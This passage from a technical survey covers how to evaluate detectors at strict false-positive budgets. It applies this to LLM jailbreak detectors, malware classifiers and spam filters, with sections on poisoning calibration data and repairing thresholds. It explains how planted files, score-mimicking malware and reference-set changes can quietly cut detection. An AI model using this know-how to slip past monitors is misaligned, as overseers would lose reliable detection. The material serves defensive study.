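All figures are averages over the 12 families. On Llama-3, the linear probe had the lower AUC but detected more than twice as many jailbreaks at the 1% budget. On Llama-2, the perplexity filter ranked prompts only slightly better than chance but still beat MTK at that budget. It caught every prompt in one family, which relies on strange-looking suffixes, but few prompts in the others. Its ROC curve presumably rises steeply at first and then stays close to the diagonal, which gives a poor AUC but some useful detection at a strict budget.

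Averages hide even larger gaps between AUC and detection rate. For that same suffix family on Llama-3, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 but detected only 0.2% of the prompts at the 5% FPR budget. If the scores followed two normal distributions with equal spread, that AUC would imply a detection rate of about 55% at the detector's actual FPR of 3.2%. On Llama-2, detection of the same family jumped from 11.4% to 100% as the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. The prompts evidently had very similar scores, mostly just below the threshold, so a small change in the threshold can determine whether the detector catches most of a family.

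Tehabsim and colleagues distinguish such cases from ranking failures, in which a detector scores attacks no higher than benign prompts. Lowering the threshold can recover attacks that scored just below it, but it also causes more false alarms. When the ranking is bad, a new threshold recovers very little, and the detector itself needs to change. Reporting AUC beside the TPR helps tell the two kinds of failure apart, which is a reason to keep AUC in the results.

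MTK's reference prompts, which play a role similar to training data, also affect which attacks it detects. Replacing 200 of the 800 malicious references with examples resembling the suffix attack raised detection of that attack on Llama-3 from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered average detection of the other 11 families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, another of the language models, detection of the suffix family varied from 0% to 100% depending on which references were randomly drawn, while the overall AUC changed relatively little. Nobody was attacking the detector in these tests, but they show that a change in the data behind the scores can redistribute detection among types of attack without much effect on the AUC.

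The results at a 1% FPR are rough, because each threshold depended on about ten benign prompts and was tested on only 500. The actual FPRs ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%. A 1% FPR is also ten times the 0.1% usual in malware detection. But the broad pattern is unlikely to be noise, because no detector based on the language model's internal signals averaged more than 41.6% detection at 1% on any of the four models.

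### When AUC is the better measure

AUC suits tasks that use the ranking itself. An analyst with a long queue of suspicious files may work down from the highest score without setting a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues accept AUC for such uses and limit their criticism to products that must meet a low FPR. AUC also helps researchers who publish a model without knowing who will use it. The FPR budgets in the Python-package study ranged from 0.1% for the public repository to 10% for one company's list, and a single TPR could not describe performance at both.

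AUC is also less noisy than TPR at a strict false-positive budget, because it uses every benign file rather than only the ten or so with the highest scores. On a small test set, it may be the only measure that can be estimated with any precision.

AUC sometimes leads to the same choice of detector as a comparison at a fixed TPR. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors that warn when a reinforcement-learning agent meets an unfamiliar situation. The detector with the highest AUC also had the lowest FPR at a 95% TPR for eight of nine types of anomaly. This supports using AUC to choose a detector when users must catch nearly every anomaly. It is weak evidence for choosing by AUC under a strict false-positive budget, because a detector may need an FPR far above 0.1% to reach a 95% TPR.

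Replacing AUC with another single number can be worse. *REALIS* (2026) evaluates detectors of AI-generated images at a fixed threshold of 0.5. On its hardest set of images, the detectors' rankings by F1 score and by AUC were only weakly correlated (rank correlation 0.35). The detector ranked second by F1 flagged 59% of real photographs. F1 doesn't count the benign items that a detector correctly lets through, so a detector that flags far too many items can still score well.

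### Partial AUC and logarithmic axes

Partial AUC is the area under the curve up to a chosen FPR. Dividing it by that FPR gives

(1/α) × ∫ TPR(*u*) d*u*, from *u* = 0 to α,

which is the average detection rate over all budgets from 0 to α. For α = 0.1%, it is 73% for the clean model in the normal-distribution example and 0.07% after 0.5% of benign files move up. Full AUC made the same change look negligible.

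Partial AUC still depends only on the order of the test scores, so it can't show whether a threshold is bad. The next table compares the measures on the three problems from the start of this section.

| Case in the example | AUC | Average TPR below 0.1% FPR | FPR in use | TPR in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model and threshold | 0.9977 | 73% | 0.1% | 82% |
| All scores 1 lower, threshold carried over | 0.9977 | 73% | 0.002% | 46% |
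| 0.5% of benign files moved up, threshold recomputed | 0.9931 | 0.07% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 99 planted calibration files in 100,000 | 0.9977 | 73% | 0.001% | 40% |

Only the last two columns show all three. To fill them in, a researcher has to set the threshold as an operator would and then apply it to files that were not used to set it.

A logarithmic FPR axis makes the strict end of the curve visible by giving each tenfold range the same width. On a plot 10 centimetres wide that runs from 0.001% to 100%, an FPR of 0.1% is 4 centimetres from the left. Nguyen and colleagues plot their curves this way. The scale also magnifies the noisiest part of the data. A test set of 10,000 benign files cannot produce an FPR between zero and 0.01%, and each of the first few steps in the curve depends on a single file. Marking the points that represent one, ten and 100 false alarms would help readers judge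 how far to trust the left end.

### Detection rates with honest intervals

The TPR at a fixed false-positive budget is subject to sampling error from both the malicious files used to measure it and the benign files used to set the threshold. An interval calculated from the malicious files alone can badly understate the uncertainty. With 10,000 malicious test files, a TPR of 82% has a 95% interval of about 81% to 83%. Chance variation in 10,000 benign calibration files adds much more uncertainty. At a 0.1% budget, the resulting 95% range of the realised FPR corresponds to TPRs of 76% to 86% in the normal-distribution example.

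Resampling can account for uncertainty from both the calibration files and the malicious test files. A program redraws both sets at random, with replacement, then recomputes the threshold and measures the TPR. Repeating this many times gives a range of TPRs. Tehabsim and colleagues estimated their uncertainty from 2,000 resamples. The method works poorly when only one or two benign files lie above the threshold, since it can't produce a benign score higher than any in the sample. It also keeps the model fixed, so researchers have to retrain several times to measure how much the model varies between training runs.

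A comparison of two models should include an interval for the difference between them, calculated on the same files. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) does this for AUC, reporting that one detector's was 0.023 lower than another's, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.043. The study also shows how to report precision when attacks are rare. An earlier version discarded attacks until they made up 2% of the test data. Keeping all the attacks and reweighting them instead made the interval for one detector less than half as wide. That detector had an AUC of 0.879, but at a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every correct one.

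Reporting counts alongside rates makes it obvious when a sample is small. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026), which looks for malicious circuits hidden in chip designs, lists the TPR and threshold for FPR limits of 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%, and notes that the strictest limit allows 11 false alarms. Its best model caught 55.56% of the malicious circuit elements at that limit. The published share of malicious elements implies there were only 72, so the model caught 40 of them, and the 95% interval for its TPR is roughly 44% to 67%.

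### What a poisoning study should report

The main result should be the comparison proposed earlier, between a clean model and a poisoned one at both its carried-over and recomputed thresholds. For each case, researchers should report the threshold, the realised FPR, the TPR and the number of files behind each rate. They should choose the false-positive budgets before they see the results and include at least one that a malware vendor could use, such as 0.1%. They should also say where the calibration files came from and whether the attacker could have influenced them.

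To measure the effect of an attack on the calibration set, researchers should keep the model fixed and compare the clean and contaminated thresholds on a separate set of benign and malicious files with trusted labels. The difference in TPR is then the damage from contamination alone, because the model has not been retrained.

If an attack targets particular files, as a backdoor does, the study should report detection of those files separately. Results by malware family would also show whether an attack or a defence has raised detection of one family while lowering it for others.

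If retrained clean models have TPRs between 78% and 86% at a 0.1% false-positive budget, a poisoned model's TPR of 79% is weak evidence that poisoning did harm. Plotting full ROC curves for the clean and poisoned models together, with a logarithmic false-positive axis, would let operators with other budgets look up the TPRs at those budgets. Better still, researchers could publish the score and label of every calibration and test file so that anyone could recompute the thresholds.

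## Ways to protect or repair a threshold

The simplest repair is to recompute the threshold whenever the vendor retrains the model. In the normal-distribution example, this completely undid the effect of poisoning that lowered every score by the same amount. When poisoning pushed a few benign files above most of the malware, recomputing kept the false-positive rate at its target, but the detector missed almost all the malware. An early test on a spam filter had a similar result.

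### New thresholds for a poisoned spam filter

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) poisoned SpamBayes, a popular open-source spam filter, and then tried to repair it. SpamBayes learns from labelled mail how strongly each word suggests spam, and combines this evidence for the words in a new message into a score between 0 and 1. By default, a message scoring up to 0.15 counts as legitimate, one above 0.9 counts as spam, and anything in between is "unsure".

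The poisoned messages were correctly labelled as spam but contained a huge number of ordinary words. After training on them, the filter treated those words as signs of spam, so legitimate mail received higher spam scores. When poisoned messages made up 1% of the 10,000 training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

Nelson and colleagues reasoned that the attack also raises the scores of spam, so new thresholds might still separate the two. Their procedure has four steps:

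1. Split the training set in half and train a filter on one half.
2. Score the messages in the other half.
3. For each possible threshold *t*, count the spam messages that score below it, *S*, and the legitimate messages that score above it, *H*, and calculate *g*(*t*) = *S*/(*S* + *H*).
4. Place the lower threshold where *g* is 0.05 and the upper one where *g* is 0.95. A second version uses 0.10 and 0.90.

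The upper threshold has 19 spam messages scoring below it for every legitimate message scoring above it. The rule therefore fixes the ratio between two kinds of error, not the FPR.

In a preliminary test, the filter with new thresholds never marked a legitimate message as spam, however much of the training data was poisoned, and it marked only a moderate number as unsure. But it marked almost all spam as unsure rather than as spam, even at 1% poisoning.

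It isn't clear how much of this loss came from the scores and how much from the rule. Nelson and colleagues concluded that the defence had failed to separate the two kinds of mail, and planned to try other thresholds. Judging by their numbers, tied scores may have played a part. The scored half contained about 2,500 spam messages. If nearly all of them scored below the upper threshold, a *g* of exactly 0.95 would put about 130 legitimate messages, or roughly 5%, above it. Yet the filter marked no legitimate test messages as spam, so the rule may have set the threshold too high because many messages shared a score. A threshold set from the legitimate scores alone might have caught more spam, but checking this would require the scores.

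If poisoning has damaged the ranking, the repair has to start with the training data. The same paper tests a method for finding harmful messages called Reject On Negative Impact. It trains a small filter on 20 messages, with and without the suspect message, and compares the errors on 50 others, averaging over five random draws. The test flagged every message from the ordinary-words attack and none of 120 normal spam messages. Each attack message caused the small filter to misjudge an average of at least 6.8 more of roughly 25 legitimate messages, compared with at most 4.4 for normal spam.

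The test missed poison aimed at one particular future email, because such poison has little effect on existing mail. It would also miss much of the damage that matters at a low false-positive rate. If a poisoned file raised the scores of 0.5% of benign files, a sample of 25 benign files would contain none of the affected ones 88% of the time.

### A frozen set of trusted benign files

A recomputed threshold is reliable only if it is computed from trustworthy files. An operator can collect benign files once, check where they came from, and then lock the set so that nobody can plant files in it later. Every new model is then calibrated on the same files. The set can also support other defences, such as capping the false-positive rate of a detector that keeps learning, because the operator needs trusted files to measure that rate.

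Balachandran proved that such a set protects the FPR even against an attacker who knows its contents and the detector's code. The proof covers the detector with gated admission described earlier, but the reasoning applies more generally. The FPR depends only on how new benign items score compared with the frozen ones, and the attacker controls neither group. The protection also requires new benign items to come from the same population as the frozen ones.

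A frozen set does not protect detection if malware looks benign to the model. Balachandran tested this by moving each outlier part of the way towards the nearest normal item in the frozen set. The average FPR fell slightly, from 5.8% to 4.5%, but detection fell from 61.5% to 21.6% when the outliers moved a quarter of the way, and to 4.1% when they moved halfway.

The set also goes out of date. Balachandran set a threshold once, on training data, and its FPR averaged 1.94 times the target, ranging from 1.3 to 2.2 times across model families. A threshold set on fresh normal data met the target. Adjusting the old data for a change in the mean did not help. Adjusting for the spread as well closed about 75% of the gap when the new data's true mean and spread were known, but only about 38% when the program had to estimate them from incoming data.

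None of this data was malware, and age may not be the whole explanation, because the old threshold came from data used to build the detector, which can also make a threshold too low. Canale's month-by-month test on Windows files is better evidence of how ageing affects a malware detector. A fixed score scale does not prevent the effects of ageing either. Berlin notes that changes in legitimate behaviour shift the actual FPR at every setting, whatever the calibration method.

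The labels in a frozen set can improve with age, because the operator can rescan the files months later and remove any that antivirus products have since recognised as malware. Meanwhile, the software becomes less typical of what customers run. An operator could set the threshold on a newer set, keep the old one as a reference, and investigate when the two give different results.

### Comparing two calibration sets

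To compare the sets fairly, the operator scores both with one fixed model that was trained on neither. Otherwise, a difference between the thresholds could come from retraining. The operator then sets a threshold on the new set and counts how many files in the old set it flags.

Suppose each set has 100,000 files and the budget is 0.1%, so *k* is 100. The realised FPR of a threshold set on either one has a standard deviation of about 10% of its value (1/√*k*). Both sets contribute this noise, so the difference between the two FPRs has a standard deviation of about 14% (√2 × 10%). If both sets are clean, the new threshold would flag about 100 old files, with a standard deviation of about 14.

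The next table assumes that the old set is clean. The last column gives the probability that two clean sets would produce a count at least as far from 100 in the same direction.

| Change to the new set | FPR of the new threshold | Old files flagged, on average | Probability with two clean sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 high-scoring files planted | 0.090% | 90 | 26% |
| 25 high-scoring files planted | 0.075% | 75 | 3.5% |
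| 50 high-scoring files planted | 0.050% | 50 | 0.003% |
| 50 of the top 100 benign files removed | 0.150% | 150 | 0.07% |

A halved FPR is easy to detect, but a 10% shift is much too small to distinguish from sampling noise. For a 10% shift to be two standard deviations from the expected count, *k* would have to be 800, which requires 800,000 files in each set. However, a shift that small does limited damage. In the normal-distribution example, reducing the FPR from 0.1% to 0.09% lowers detection by only about one percentage point.

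These probabilities assume independent files. A single unusual program with 50 versions in the new set can change the count by 50, so the operator should count related files together. Files that appear in both sets reduce both the noise and the sensitivity of the comparison.

The comparison cannot detect contamination that affects both sets equally, such as a steady share of malware that antivirus products miss. It also cannot show why the sets differ, since a new development tool that makes harmless programs look suspicious could have the same effect as 50 planted files. To find the cause, the operator has to inspect the highest-scoring files in the new set, which is manageable with *k* = 100.

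### Correcting the quantile without labels

Balachandran proposes a method for operators who cannot label recent files. It sets the threshold directly on the scores of incoming data, which follow changes in benign software but also include some malware. Let π be the share of malware in the stream. The benign files above a threshold are only part of everything above it, so

(1 − π) × FPR ≤ share of the stream flagged.

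If the threshold flags at most α(1 − π) of the stream, the FPR is at most α, whatever the malware's scores are.

The method estimates π from p-values, which it computes by comparing each new score with the old calibration scores, as in conformal outlier detection. If benign software has not changed, half of the benign files have p-values above 0.5, while obvious malware has very low p-values. Suppose 4,800 of 10,000 recent files have p-values above 0.5. Then about 9,600 files are benign, and the estimate of π is 4%.

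The method adds a margin for chance to this estimate and another to the threshold. At a 95% confidence setting, the first margin raises the estimate of π to 6.7%. A 10% budget would then let 9.3% of the stream score above the threshold. The second margin lowers that share to about 8.0%, so the method sets the threshold at the score that about 8.0% of recent files exceed.

If benign scores have risen since the old set was collected, fewer p-values exceed 0.5 and the estimate of π is too high. This error is safe because it only makes the threshold stricter. Malware that scores like ordinary benign software can make the estimate too low. Balachandran's guarantee therefore requires the drift to raise the estimate at least as much as such malware lowers it. An operator who doubts this can use a fixed upper limit on π instead.

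When π is low, as it is in many malware streams, underestimating it hardly affects the FPR. If 1% of the stream is malware and the FPR budget is 0.1%, assuming there is no malware would raise the FPR to at most 0.101%, apart from sampling error.

Balachandran tested the method in 1,695 runs in which the old threshold's FPR exceeded its 10% target by at least a fifth and outliers made up no more than 10% of the stream. The new threshold's FPR stayed below the target in every run and averaged 4.2%. Its median detection rate was 67% of what a threshold set with true labels achieved. That figure was 81% when outliers made up 1% of the stream and 54% at 10%.

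These results do not carry over to strict malware budgets because the margin on the threshold shrinks slowly as the number of files grows. At a 0.1% budget and the same confidence setting, the method needs almost two million recent files before it can flag anything. With a fixed upper limit on π, an operator could instead use the binomial calculation from the umbrella algorithm, which needs only about 3,000 files at this budget.

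The other problem remains no matter how many files there are. Detected malware uses up part of the flagged share, as undetected malware does in a contaminated calibration set. With a 0.1% budget and 1% malware, the detector can catch at most 9.9% of the malware, but with a 10% budget and 5% malware, there is no such limit.

### When drift and contamination look the same

A better method could do well on many streams, but Balachandran proved that every method without labels has a similar limit in the worst case. The proof compares two situations that produce identical scores.

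Without labels, any method must treat malware and a change in benign software alike if they produce the same distribution of scores. For example, a threshold may have been set to flag the top α of the old benign scores. Malware could then make up a share π of the stream, with scores distributed exactly like those top benign scores, while the benign files stay the same. The unlabeled data would be identical if the stream contained no malware but benign software had changed so that high scores were more common by exactly the same amount.

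Now let *u* be the share of the malware that a chosen threshold flags in the stream with malware. Because the malware scores like the top α of benign files, the threshold also flags a share α*u* of the benign files. The share of the whole stream flagged is

π*u* + (1 − π)α*u* = *u*(π + α(1 − π)).

In the stream without malware, all the flagged files are benign, so this share is the FPR. Keeping it at or below α requires

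*u* ≤ α / (π + α(1 − π)).

A threshold below the old one would catch all the malware, but in the stream without malware it would flag at least π + α(1 − π) of the benign files, which is more than α. The limit on *u* is therefore the highest detection rate that any method can guarantee while controlling false alarms in the stream without malware. An operator with labels could keep the old threshold when the stream contains malware and catch all of it at an FPR of α.

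| Share of malware, π | Ceiling at α = 10% | Ceiling at α = 1% | Ceiling at α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 1% | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 5% | 69% | 17% | 2% |

Balachandran compares the measured 67% with the 69% ceiling for 5% outliers. At the budgets used for malware, the ceiling is much lower, and it falls quickly once the share of malware exceeds the budget.

The ceiling applies to malware that imitates the highest-scoring benign files. The detection rate for other malware can be higher, as it was in some of Balachandran's runs, but an operator without labels cannot know which case applies.

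An analyst who could judge files reliably would need to check only a handful of those above the old threshold to tell these two situations apart. With 1% malware and a 0.1% false-positive budget, about 91% of those files are malicious in one stream and none are in the other. Checking suspicious files is therefore a better use of effort than refining the estimate of π.

### Correcting a few files instead of the threshold

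Some false alarms require a change to the model rather than the threshold. The macro detector in *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* regularly flagged 58 harmless files, and no usable threshold would have cleared them. Adding their hashes (digital fingerprints) to a list of allowed files did not work either, because a document's hash changes whenever someone edits and saves it.

The team's solution was to adjust the model on the customer's machine each time a user reported a false alarm. The model in production used boosted trees, which cannot easily absorb a single correction, so they built a second one from MalConv. Its last step multiplies a file's features *x* by a list of weights *w* and adds up the results to give a score. When a harmless file has a score *s* that is too high, the update is

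new *w* = *w* − (1 + *s*) *x* / ‖*x*‖²,

where ‖*x*‖² is the sum of the squared features. This gives the file a new score of exactly −1, on the benign side of the model's boundary at zero, with the smallest possible change to the weights. Files with similar features also score lower, so one correction can clear many related documents. It can also lower the scores of malware that resembles them.

The team presented the 58 files one at a time, in 200 random orders, and corrected the model after each error. The uncorrected MalConv model flagged 34 of the files. With corrections, it averaged 2.51 errors and never made more than five. Ordinary gradient updates, which made smaller changes, left at least 13 errors.

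The corrections also shifted the scores of other files. At the old threshold, detection on the large test set fell from 58% to 28%, while the FPR fell from 0.1% to about 0.0014%. Recomputing the threshold for a 0.1% FPR restored detection to 58%, and the model still passed all 58 files. A customer needs to send the vendor only a few kilobytes of weights for this, so the documents can stay private.

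Switching models has the larger drawback. The boosted trees caught 99.65% of malicious macros at about the same FPR, but they flagged all 58 harmless files. The team therefore suggests switching only customers who report such a false alarm, and moving them back when a new version of the main model handles their files correctly. Both models could also run together, with a lower-priority alert when they disagree.

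A wrong correction is dangerous because the update always follows the user's label completely. If a user marks a malicious file as harmless, the model will pass that file and probably others like it. An attacker might try to persuade a user to do this.

To catch such mistakes, the team grouped the training files into 1,024 clusters and stored each cluster's centre, size and share of malware. Before accepting a correction, the program checks how it would change the verdicts on these centres. The paper calls the result an estimate of AUC, but the formula measures accuracy. When the team swapped the labels of training files, the estimated damage closely tracked the actual change in AUC on the test set.

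This check can stop a correction that ruins the whole model, but it is poorly suited to a strict FPR budget. The paper suggests a limit of 0.05 on the drop, which is 50 times the entire area under the ROC curve below a 0.1% FPR. A corrected model could therefore pass the check and still miss most of the malware that the detector used to catch. Since the vendor already recomputes the threshold after a correction, it could run trusted malware through the corrected model at the same time and reject any correction that greatly reduces detection overall or in any one family.
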